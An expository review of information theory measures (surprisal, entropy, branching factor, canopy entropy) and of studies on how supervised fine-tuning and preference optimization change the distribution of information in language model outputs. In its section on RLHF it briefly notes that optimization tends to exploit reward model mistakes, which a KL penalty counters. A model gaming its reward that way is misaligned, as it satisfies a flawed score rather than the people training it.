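# Does preference optimization change how information is distributed across generated text?

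## Surprisal, information density and preference optimization

Preference optimization is a stage in training language models that shifts them towards answers that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. It comes after a model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. Most widely used chatbots have been through some version of it. Its effects on helpfulness and tone are familiar, but its effect on how information is distributed across an answer is less obvious. The information might be spread evenly, concentrated in the opening sentences, or diluted by words that add little. Studying this requires a measure of information, and the usual one comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory.

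### Surprisal and entropy

At every point in a text, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The surprisal of the token that actually follows is the negative logarithm of its probability in that context:

s(wₜ) = −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and one with probability 1 carries none. The surprisal of an utterance is the sum of the surprisals of its words, each taken in context, as Levy and Jaeger set out in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*.

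Entropy is the surprisal to expect before the next token arrives, averaged over all the candidates in proportion to their probabilities:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

If four continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits, although any of the three unlikely tokens would still have a surprisal of 6.6 bits if it occurred. A text's entropy rate is its average entropy per token. Its information profile is the sequence of surprisal or entropy values from first token to last. Psycholinguists, who mostly work with surprisal, call this a surprisal contour.

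### Why an even spread might be efficient

Many linguists suspect that people spread information fairly evenly across what they say. Jaeger (2010), *Redundancy and reduction*, gives the standard wording of this idea, called the uniform information density (UID) hypothesis. Under UID, when grammar allows several ways to express a message, speakers prefer the one that spreads its information more evenly, other things being equal. The preference need not be conscious.

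One argument for uniform information density is based on treating speech as a noisy channel with limited capacity. Some information is lost if a speaker puts more into each word than the channel can carry, but staying far below capacity wastes time. The best policy is therefore a steady rate just under the limit, which means roughly the same surprisal on every word.

Levy and Jaeger gave a separate argument from the listener's effort, and it needs no channel at all. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, wrote that effort as

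effort ∝ Σ sₜᵏ + c·N

where N is the number of words, c is a fixed cost per word and k sets how steeply effort climbs with surprisal. If k is 1, the arrangement of the information makes no difference: twelve bits cost the same in one lump as in a thin trickle, apart from the charge for length. If k is greater than 1, peaks are disproportionately expensive. With k = 2, four words of 3 bits cost 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36, while words of 6, 4, 1 and 1 bits cost 36 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 54. For a fixed length and a fixed total, the even spread is the unique minimum.

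Length involves a separate trade-off. If the effort of processing a word is the square of its surprisal, spreading twelve bits evenly over eight words instead of four lowers the total from 36 to 18. But each word also takes the speaker a fixed effort c, so the longer version is better only when c is below 4.5. Uniform information density (UID) is therefore not in itself an argument against long answers, since the better length depends on c.

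### What speakers and readers do

The best-known evidence concerns the optional "that" in English relative clauses, as in "the family (that) you cook for". Without "that", the first word of the clause both marks its start and supplies part of its content. Levy and Jaeger collected 3,452 relative clauses where "that" was optional from Switchboard, a corpus of American telephone conversations. To avoid circularity, they estimated how surprising the first word would be in a version of the corpus with every optional "that" removed. Speakers were more likely to say "that" when the clause would otherwise have begun with a high-surprisal word.

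Jaeger's later study covered 6,716 clauses like the one in "I know (that) you need to go" and controlled for rival explanations, including hesitation, ambiguity and clause length. "Guess" takes such a clause 62.3 percent of the time, so the clause has a surprisal of only about 0.7 bits, and speakers add "that" in 1 percent of cases. "Worry" takes one only 3.2 percent of the time, so the clause has a surprisal of about 5 bits, and speakers add "that" in 75 percent of cases. Information density was the strongest single predictor in the analysis. But verbs differ in other ways too, and once Jaeger gave each verb its own baseline rate of "that", the contribution of information density fell from 263 to 7.1 on the chi-square scale, though it remained significant. Because information was estimated from the verb alone, the effect of information density overlaps heavily with other differences between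 verbs, and it is hard to know how much of the original effect is due to UID.

The second argument requires effort to grow faster than surprisal. Meister and colleagues fitted the formula above to English reading times from four corpora and to judgments of whether sentences are acceptable. Exponents above 1 fitted the acceptability judgments clearly better with nearly every language model they tried. Exponents slightly above 1 fitted the reading times about as well as 1 did, and no test rejected a linear relationship.

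A much larger analysis later supported a linear relationship between surprisal and reading time. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, used six datasets with over 2.2 million data points and a more flexible statistical method. A model with reading time proportional to surprisal predicted unseen data better than any of the steeper or shallower curves they tested. Four of the five authors had also worked on the 2021 paper, so the two results don't come from rival groups. They add that UID could still hold in principle, because k could be above 1 by too little for any reading experiment to detect.

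One exception in their data was the self-paced reading part of the Natural Stories corpus, where a slightly steeper curve fit better. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, point out that the original release of those reading times was misaligned by one word, so I would not rely on this exception. On present evidence, the effort argument has little support from reading, though the noisy-channel argument does not depend on that support.

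*Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices* (Juzek, 2024) challenges the claim about speakers more broadly. It used 936 sentence pairs covering nine English constructions, each pairing a sentence from a corpus with a constructed alternative, and tested whether the corpus sentence was the one with more evenly distributed information. Two measures of evenness identified the corpus sentence 53 and 52 percent of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the more common construction (55 percent). Choosing the sentence with the lower average surprisal did better, at 64 percent. Juzek acknowledges that this result is partly circular, since rare constructions have high surprisal because people seldom use them. It is consistent, though, with *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026), whose title states its main finding. Published positive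 results on UID still outnumber mixed and negative ones by more than three to one in Juzek's count, though some null results may have gone unpublished.

Text can have even surprisal and still be hard to predict, as one of Juzek's sentence pairs shows. The surprisals in "It is tough to score" range from 0.3 to 8.1 bits and average 4.6. Those in "To score is tough" are much more even, but every word is hard to predict, and the average is 8.1 bits.

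### Measuring evenness: three answers in bits

What counts as even is itself open to choice. Global uniformity concerns how far the values stray from their average μ over the whole text, and local uniformity how far they jump from one token to the next. Meister and colleagues gave formulas for both, which later work has largely kept:

global: (1/N) Σ (sₜ − μ)²

local: (1/(N−1)) Σ (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)²

Lower values mean that information is spread more evenly across the text. In the study's data, the global measure explained human responses better than the local one, and it worked best when μ was the average surprisal for the language instead of the sentence.

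Three invented answers show how these numbers vary. The first spreads its information evenly. The second is front-loaded, with a large share of its information near the beginning. The third is the first answer padded at the end with four almost entirely predictable tokens.

| Answer | Surprisal per token (bits) | Total | Mean | Share in first half | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
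| Front-loaded | 6, 4, 1, 1 | 12 | 3 | 83% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Padded | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 14 | 1.75 | 86% | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The padded answer has the largest share of its information in the first half of the three, but only because its second half is filled with predictable words. No information has moved earlier, and its first four tokens are the same as those of the even answer. Comparing the totals with the token counts reveals the padding, since four more tokens add only 2 bits. A study that reports only shares, or that stretches every answer to the same length before averaging, cannot distinguish padding from front-loading.

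The variance figures can also mislead. Padding lowers the mean, and variance tends to shrink with it, so the padded answer looks far more even than the front-loaded one. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean corrects for scale and gives about 0.71 for both. Rearranging the front-loaded answer as 6, 1, 4, 1 leaves its global variance at 4.5 but more than triples its local variance, to 14.3.

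### Long texts are not flat

Grammar alone prevents human writing from spreading information perfectly evenly, so it is not a uniform baseline for comparison. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) cites work by Clark and colleagues, who found that real word orders spread information more evenly than most artificial reorderings, but that only linguistically implausible grammars produced perfectly uniform profiles.

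Over longer stretches, the shape also depends on how much context the measurement uses. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Uniform Information Density* describes a 2002 finding by Genzel and Charniak that average surprisal rises from the first sentence to the last in *Wall Street Journal* articles. Their estimates used only nearby words. Someone who has read the article from the start already knows the names and the topic, so a word that looks surprising in isolation may not surprise that reader. Given the full context, the rate could therefore be steady, as UID leads one to expect, even though these estimates rise.

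The fluctuations in surprisal also have structure. In *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024) found that a word's place in the hierarchy of a text (which paragraph, which sentence, which step of the argument) helps to predict its surprisal. In a follow-up, *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025) fitted waves of different lengths to texts in six languages and found periodic patterns in all of them. In five of the six languages, the waves fitted best when their length matched the elementary discourse unit, a segment of roughly one clause. Surprisal falls just before a boundary and rises sharply after it. In the German texts, average surprisal was 1.07 for the last token before a sentence boundary and 7.06 for the first token after it.

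These patterns explain only part of the variation. In English, the waves cut the prediction error from 9.91 to 9.46, compared with a baseline that already included the boundary positions. The patterns still matter when comparing language models, because an answer split into ten bullet points has more boundaries than the same content in two paragraphs and would probably show more peaks for that reason alone.

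### Whose surprisal?

A surprisal value depends on both the text and the model, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to treating models as interchangeable. They compared the intermediate predictions at every layer of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, three small models that psycholinguists often use. In Pythia, the final prediction gained probability gradually, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa much of the change came at the last step. RoBERTa also learned from context on both sides of a word, whereas someone reading left to right has only the preceding context. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues therefore argue that a correlation between surprisal and human reading times explains little about how people read.

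This seems right as a point about theories of the mind. It is a weaker objection to using surprisal to describe text, where the final numbers matter more than how a model computes them. At the final layer, the probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92. But agreement with people's own guesses was only moderate (0.45 at best) and was weaker for unlikely words. The practical rule is to compare two texts using the same model, one that wrote neither of them, and to repeat the comparison with another such model.

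The model that measures surprisal must also have the same context. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) measured image captions in 30 languages with and without the picture, and found that information in the same captions was more evenly distributed, both globally and locally, with the picture. For a chatbot's answer, the equivalent context is the user's question, so a model that scores the answer without the question will produce a different surprisal profile.

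Three quantities are easy to run together at this point: the writer's own entropy, the surprisal of the text to an outside reader, and the factual content per word. The first two have an exact relation. At any position, if the writer draws its token from its own distribution,

average surprisal to the reader = writer's entropy + KL(writer ‖ reader)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the writer's probabilities depart from the reader's, and it is never negative. Suppose training raises the writer's probability for one of the four continuations from 0.25 to 0.97, while the outside reader still assigns 0.25 to each. The writer's entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24, but the reader's surprisal stays at exactly 2 bits whichever token appears. Training can therefore make a model much more confident without making its text more predictable to others.

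Neither quantity measures factual content. A wrong date usually has higher surprisal than the right one. The choice between "big" and "large" can have a full bit of entropy even when it doesn't affect the facts. "Paris is the capital of France" states a fact, but its last word has almost no surprisal for any current model. Measuring factual content requires counting the claims in an answer and checking them.

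### What preference optimization does to probabilities

A base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues that training on example answers, still aiming to lower the surprisal of each answer token given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT does not compare one answer with another.

Preference optimization starts from comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices a reward model learns to give any answer a score, usually on the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this tends to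 find and exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore charge a penalty for leaving a reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT, and maximize

average reward − β · KL(new ‖ reference)

where β sets the price of departure. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, then with β = 1 the higher-scoring answer has probability 0.73 after optimization, and the entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to 0.84. With β = 0.1, its probability is more than 0.9999 and the entropy is almost zero.

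Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves the same formula for the reward. The result is β times the logarithm of the new model's probability over the reference model's, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore train directly on the preference pairs, widening the reward gap between the better and the worse answer, without a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training.

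The formula reveals little about how information is distributed within an answer. Taking negative logarithms shows that the surprisal of a whole answer under the new model is its old surprisal, minus reward/β, plus a constant (in nats). This equation has no term for evenness or position. Entropy need not fall either. If the reference model favors one answer nine to one and the reward favors the other strongly enough, the two can end up equally likely, which raises entropy. The outcome depends on what the reward favors. For example, a reward that favors familiar wording would push the model further towards text that was already likely.

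Nor does a single score for the whole answer mean an equal change at every token. Under the optimal solution, a token's probability changes by the factor

V(text including the token) / V(text before it)

where V is the average of exp(reward/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer from there. Tokens that leave the prospects of reward where they were keep their old probabilities. If raters cared only about the first word, all of the change would sit in the first word, and the rest of the answer would follow from it just as the reference model would have written it.

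Real training has finite data and imperfect reward models and stops short of this optimum, so a given model's behavior has to be measured. Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot mixes the effects of preference optimization with those of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because imitating a narrow set of example answers can also lower entropy and change the length and format of the text. The effect of preference optimization can be isolated by comparing the SFT model with the model that preference training made from it, on the same prompts.

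## Entropy at each position in base and aligned models

The writer's own entropy is the easiest of these quantities to measure because it requires only the model and some samples of its output. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) tracked it from the first token onward in base models and their aligned versions. They call a model "aligned" if it has had instruction or preference training, so most of their comparisons mix the effects of preference optimization and SFT, though a smaller set of experiments separates the two.

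### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues express entropy as a branching factor, the exponential of the entropy rate:

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the whole answer in nats and N is its length in tokens. The name comes from picturing all possible answers as paths through a tree. An answer with entropy H is as uncertain as a choice among exp(H) equally likely answers, and a tree that splits B ways at each of N steps has Bᴺ endpoints. Setting the two equal gives the formula. A branching factor of 4 therefore means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it picked each token from four equally likely ones.

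In the earlier example of four continuations, the branching factor is 4 when all four are equally likely and 1.18 when one has probability 0.97. Over twenty tokens, a branching factor of 4 gives about a trillion equally likely texts, while 1.18 gives about 29. Halving the branching factor removes one bit of entropy per token, whatever the starting level.

A single branching factor doesn't show where in a text the entropy is. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that write two-token texts. One model has two equally likely options at each token. The other has four equally likely options for the first token, which then determines the second. Both have 2 bits of entropy in total and a branching factor of 2, but all of the second model's entropy is in the first token. To measure how entropy varies with position, they computed the branching factor separately for every five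 tokens of output.

The value was estimated from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, because an exact calculation would have to cover every possible output. For short outputs, the estimate is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over all steps. For long outputs, it is the average surprisal of the sampled tokens, which takes much less computation. This works because a sampled token's surprisal equals the entropy on average, given the text before it. The errors at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tokens. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the error became small within about 20 tokens.

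The estimates are biased downward because a small sample tends to miss rare, high-entropy continuations. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of samples from 4 to 64, the estimated entropy kept rising, and they recommend treating the absolute values as lower bounds. The values also depend on how a tokenizer splits words, so they are directly comparable only between models with the same tokenizer.

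### The drop after alignment

The main experiments used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, in base and aligned versions. There were five tasks:

- answering exam questions from the MMLU benchmark
- writing on a topic while avoiding banned words
- continuing news reports
- continuing stories
- continuing strings of random tokens

Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and then applied nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 90 percent. They computed entropy over these remaining tokens.

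The base models' branching factor was usually two to five times that of the aligned models, a difference of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The gap was widest at the start of the output, where the branching factor was in some cases about 12 (3.6 bits) for the base model and about 1.2 (0.26 bits) for the aligned one. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The earlier *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) also found lower mean token entropy in an aligned model (0.96) than in its base model (1.48).

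The size of the drop varies widely. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four tasks. The branching factor fell in all twelve comparisons. It fell by 82 percent for Gemma on sentence completion, but by only 6 percent, from 1.23 to 1.16, for Qwen on mathematics, where the base model already had little uncertainty.

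The sampling method also affects the measured branching factor. Suppose an aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over a thousand tokens. Its full distribution has a branching factor of about 2.8, but nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only "Sure" and reduces the branching factor to 1. A base model with twelve equally likely openings would keep eleven of them. Truncation would therefore raise the ratio of the base model's branching factor to the aligned model's from about 4 to 11.

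A different cutoff can have the opposite effect. Cheng and colleagues first kept the 100 most likely tokens at each step, then 5,000. For stories, this raised the branching factor of the Llama base model from 8.24 to 17.9 and that of the instruction-tuned model from 3.07 to 6.04, so the relative reduction between the two models grew slightly, from 63 to 66 percent. Temperature also matters. When Yang and colleagues lowered it to 0.6 for science questions from MMLU, the branching factors were nearly equal, at 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its aligned version.

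The direction of the effect does not depend on truncation. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, sampled at temperature 1.0 without truncation and found lower entropy after instruction tuning in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They found higher entropy in Llama 3, but suspect a problem with the tokenizer settings. I would therefore trust the finding that alignment lowers entropy, but treat the drop from 12 to 1.2 as specific to the settings under which it was measured.

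### Why entropy falls along a text

Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually fell as the text grew longer, in both base and aligned models. Adding detail to the prompt mainly changed where the branching factor started and how fast it fell. For a given task, it ended at roughly the same level regardless of how detailed the prompt was. The decline appeared even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, so it does not require a meaningful topic.

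To separate this decline from the effect of alignment, they compared answers that a model wrote in full with answers in which they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue. In three pairs of base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped after the random block and then generally fell again as the model wrote more. The aligned models stayed in a much lower range than the base models and returned to low values faster. One aligned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a branching factor of only about 1.1 to 1.4, so noise may have distorted its curve.

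This experiment shows that entropy can be high at late positions and that it can decline without alignment. Yang and colleagues go further and attribute the decline to the model conditioning on its own output. But random tokens differ from the model's own text in both coherence and authorship. Replacing the opening with a coherent passage by another writer would better test whether authorship matters.

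A second experiment suggests that unexpected content matters more. The model received a task, a partial plan and a message about what had just happened. In one scenario, a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package either reached a corridor as planned or found a cart blocking it. The branching factor was higher after the message about the blocked corridor than after the message that the robot had reached it as planned, although both messages came from outside the model and made sense. Random characters also raised the branching factor. The effects were smaller in the more heavily aligned models.

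Other research has found that entropy rises along a text. Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families 128 tokens of human writing or code and let them continue, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token rose as the continuations grew longer, while the surprisal of the real human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly. They attribute the rise to the model eventually sampling a token it rarely saw in training, which creates an odd context that makes later tokens harder to predict. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, had already found that the entropy of generated text drifts upward in GPT-2 and in an older type of network.

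The most likely reason for the disagreement is truncation, since nucleus sampling removes most of those rare tokens. In *Mirostat* (2020), Basu and colleagues showed that the cutoff can determine whether surprisal rises or falls as the generated text gets longer. It fell with a tight cutoff, as the text became repetitive, and rose with a loose one, as the text became incoherent. Moderate settings kept it close to the level of human writing. The tasks also differed, so truncation may not be the whole explanation, but the decline that Yang and colleagues describe is probably not a general law of text generation. Falling entropy in a chatbot's answer is therefore not in itself a sign of preference optimization.

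### Nudging and prompt format

The gap between base and aligned models is widest at the start of a response, so the first few words may account for much of it. Yang and colleagues tested this with nudging, an earlier technique from Fei and colleagues. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word, and then the base model continued.

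Most of these substitutions came early in the answer. The branching factor then fell quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly, though still substantially, on MMLU. Yang and colleagues conclude that base models already contain low-entropy ways of answering, and that alignment mostly steers them towards openings, such as "Sure", that lead to such answers.

The result is suggestive, but nudging intervenes where the base model is most uncertain, so some of the drop could come from having any other model choose those words, aligned or not. Taking the words from a second base model would control for this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had also been through both SFT and preference optimization, so the experiment cannot show which of them led it to use these openings.

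Prompt format raises a similar problem. Yang and colleagues put the aligned models' prompts in the official chat template, which marks the user's message and the start of the reply, but did not use the template for the base models. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned models the same tasks with and without a template. The template lowered token entropy early in the output and usually made the answers more alike. On one story-completion task, the average semantic distance between answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. For Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had no preference optimization, the figures were 0.39 and 0.56. Some of the difference between base and aligned models could therefore come from the template, and a model can learn to respond to a template in this way from SFT alone.

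A base model may also fail to treat the prompt as a request. Cheng and colleagues asked for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. The Llama base model wrote only another question, about how Clara could decide what steps to take. Part of a base model's high entropy at the start of its output comes from uncertainty about what kind of text comes next, and a chat template removes most of that uncertainty before the answer begins. The drop from 12 to 1.2 therefore reflects a change in the task as well as in how the model answers. A fairer comparison would give both models the same plain prompt, with a few worked examples to make the task clear.

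### SFT and preference optimization compared

Comparing successive checkpoints from the same training process avoids much of this difficulty. Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints on the story task for OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints, and for a pipeline from the open-source projects RLHFlow and OpenRLHF. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) used 200 questions to measure token entropy at each stage from the base model Mistral-7B to the chatbot Zephyr.

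| Training process | Fall in branching factor at SFT | Fall at preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% (DPO) |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF | 42% | 8% (DPO or PPO) |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr | 11% | 24% (DPO) |

The OLMo-2 percentages are as published. The others are calculated from published values by comparing each stage with the one before. In the RLHFlow/OpenRLHF pipeline, the branching factor fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after SFT, then to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. SFT removed about 0.79 bits per token and preference optimization another 0.11. In Liu's results, entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounted for 70 percent of the total fall.

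Preference optimization lowered entropy further in all four cases, which is the best evidence here that it has an effect of its own. But neither SFT nor preference optimization consistently accounts for most of the drop. Liu attributes the increasing similarity of Zephyr's answers to DPO rather than SFT, but that conclusion does not apply to the entropy of OLMo-2 7B or the RLHFlow models.

The training data may explain some of the variation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied two versions of Olmo 3 7B that went through the same sequence of methods with different data. They measured how much sampled answers differed in meaning, rather than entropy. In the Think version, which learned to imitate reasoning from two other models, SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity and DPO only 4 percent. In the Instruct version,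 which was trained on broader data, SFT removed 38 percent and DPO 23 percent. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little diversity left to remove from the Think version. The comparison is imperfect because SFT for the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint.

Iterative DPO caused less narrowing than ordinary DPO and PPO in the RLHFlow/OpenRLHF pipeline. It repeatedly samples answers from the current model, collects new preferences about them and trains again. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh answers and an updated reference model expose the model to possibilities that a fixed set of preferences would miss.

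This explanation is plausible but incomplete. PPO also trains on fresh answers from the current model, and it ended at the same 2.17 as ordinary DPO. Updating the reference model should, if anything, have the opposite effect. Each round with the same reward multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward/β) again under the formula for the ideal solution, so two rounds equal one round with half the β, which usually concentrates probability further. The new preference data is a more promising explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately.

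The stage results are averages over whole answers, so they show that preference optimization lowers entropy but not whether it does so mainly at the opening. The position-by-position curves for OLMo-2 don't show this either, because they compare the base model with the DPO model and leave out the SFT checkpoint. Studies of how token choices change by position, discussed later, come closer to answering the question.

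### Low entropy at the opening is not front-loading

Alignment leaves less information, in Shannon's sense, in the opening of a text. Where the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2, alignment removed 3.3 bits per token, compared with 1 to 2.3 bits per token overall. The fact that aligned models settle on a direction early is therefore not evidence that they put their information first.

The share of information in the opening may hardly change, however, because entropy later in the answer also falls. Suppose a base model has a branching factor of 12 in the first half of an answer and 2.5 in the second, while its aligned version has 1.2 and then 1.1. The first half holds 73 percent of the base model's entropy and 66 percent of the aligned model's. Both profiles look front-loaded by share, although the aligned model's opening has less than a tenth as much information as the base model's. Aligned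 models also tend to write longer answers, which affects any average over a whole answer.

The entropy at each position doesn't show where the facts are in a response. Asked for the capital of Australia, an aligned model might begin with "Canberra" at a probability of 0.99. That word answers the question completely but has a surprisal of only about 0.01 bits. A polite sentence after it could carry far more bits because there are many ways to phrase it, so most of the entropy could come after the factual content.

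Yang and colleagues suggest that the branching factor can also be read as the information density that language models aim for to communicate efficiently. Their curves give this little support, because uniform information density (UID) predicts a roughly steady rate and the branching factor usually falls along the text. UID also concerns how predictable a text is to its audience, which the entropy of the model writing it does not measure.

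## Output length and information per token

A per-token average doesn't account for answer length, which fine-tuning also changes. Chatbots usually write longer answers than their base models, partly because reward models often score longer answers higher. In *Fine-Tuning Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue that earlier comparisons of entropy overlooked this difference in length. Their paper is a later version of the study that found a lower branching factor in all twelve of its comparisons. It also makes the more optimistic claim that longer answers from fine-tuned models stay informative, while longer text from base models becomes redundant.

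### How length affects an average

"Entropy per token" has more than one meaning when answers differ in length. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that writes two kinds of essay equally often. Short essays have 2 words, with 100 equally likely options for each, and long essays have 10 words, with 2 options for each. The branching factor weights every essay equally and comes to about 14. Weighting every word equally gives about 4.3, because most of the words are in the long essays. Cheng and colleagues call this word-weighted value "generation perplexity" and compute it as the exponential of total entropy divided by average length.

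On mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had a branching factor about 70 percent lower than its base model's, but its generation perplexity was only 51 percent lower.

Length also affects average entropy per token when entropy changes along a text. If a model starts at 4 bits per token and settles at 2, its longer outputs have a lower average, even if the entropy at each position is the same as in its shorter ones.

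### Canopy entropy

To avoid choosing between averages, Cheng and colleagues start from a total, which they call canopy entropy. The name refers to the tree of possible texts, whose canopy is the set of all finished answers. For a prompt X, an answer Y and its length N,

CE = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N] = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X)

Hₜ is the model's entropy at step t, and E is the average over many runs. The model can end the text at any step, so the sum includes uncertainty about when to stop as well as about what to write. On the right-hand side, the first term is uncertainty about length, and the second is uncertainty about content at a given length. Since a finished text determines its own length, canopy entropy is the entropy of the complete answer.

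A model with fewer options per token can have the same canopy entropy as another if it writes longer answers. Suppose one model always writes 3 tokens, with 4 equally likely options for each, and another always writes 6 tokens, with 2 equally likely options for each. Their branching factors are 4 and 2, but both have 64 equally likely answers and therefore a canopy entropy of 6 bits. Variation in length adds to the total. If a model stops after one token half the time and after two tokens otherwise, with 2 equally likely options for each token, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about length and an average of 1.5 bits about content.

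Cheng and colleagues measured canopy entropy in the base and instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models described earlier, on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. Each model produced 100 rollouts (complete sampled answers) for each of 100 prompts per task, or 240,000 in all. They sampled at temperature 1 from the 100 most likely tokens and stopped any rollout that reached 4,000 tokens. In every setting, at most 4.3 percent of rollouts reached that limit.

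After fine-tuning, the branching factor of Qwen's stories fell from 4.03 to 2.11, but their total entropy, or canopy entropy, went from 445 to 454 nats, a change within the margin of error. The published values imply that the average story grew from about 350 to 550 tokens. Gemma's stories grew from about 330 to 1,160 tokens, and their canopy entropy rose by 34 percent. In mathematics, coding and sentence completion, canopy entropy fell for all three model families.

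The story results depend heavily on the set-up. When Cheng and colleagues sampled from the 5,000 most likely tokens instead of 100, Qwen's total fell by 25 percent and Gemma's increase shrank to 4 percent, which is within the margin of error. When they put five worked examples in the prompt, the total fell in all twelve comparisons, because the short example answers led the fine-tuned models to write much shorter stories. Like a single branching factor, a total does not show where in the text the information is.

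### Longer answers and entropy per token

The claim about informative long answers is based on a correlation. For each prompt, Cheng and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between length and entropy rate across all 100 rollouts, then averaged the correlations across prompts. A positive value means that, among one model's answers to the same prompt, longer ones tend to have more entropy per token. Computing the correlation within each prompt prevents differences between easy and hard questions from creating it.

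Fine-tuning raised the correlation between output length and entropy per token in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Qwen on coding, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61, and for Gemma on mathematics, from −0.13 to 0.19. The exception was Llama on sentence completion, where it fell slightly, but not significantly. On stories, Qwen's correlation rose from −0.27 to 0.16, but Gemma's rose only from −0.17 to −0.05 and Llama's also stayed negative, so longer stories from these two models still tended to have less entropy per token.

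| Measure and set-up | Correlation rises in | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, top 100 tokens | 11 of 12 | Llama sentence completion (not significant) |
| Rank correlations, top 100 tokens | 12 of 12 | None |
| Pearson, top 5,000 tokens | 11 of 12 | Llama sentence completion (0.12 to −0.18) |
| Pearson, five worked examples | 9 of 12 | Gemma mathematics, Gemma coding, Llama coding |

The upward shift after fine-tuning is fairly robust, but the base models' correlations are less so. With 5,000 candidate tokens, five of the twelve base-model correlations were positive, though two were close to zero. Llama's correlation on stories was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.41 after. Whether base models appear increasingly redundant therefore depends partly on truncation, much as the decline in entropy along a text does.

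### Other explanations for the correlation

The correlation between output length and information per token could rise even if the later parts of long answers don't improve. Suppose every rollout from a base model has 4 bits of entropy per token for the first 10 tokens and 2 bits per token after that. A 20-token rollout averages 3 bits per token and a 40-token rollout averages 2.5, so the correlation is negative. Suppose fine-tuning then lowers the first 10 tokens to 0.5 bits each and the rest to 1 bit each. The averages become 0.75 and 0.875, so the correlation turns positive even though the later tokens have lost half their entropy.

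A steep drop at the start of the output would push the correlation in the direction that Cheng and colleagues observed. Such a drop could well be happening, because Yang and colleagues found that the gap between base and aligned models is widest there. Recomputing the correlation without the first 50 or 100 tokens of each rollout would show how much of the rise remains.

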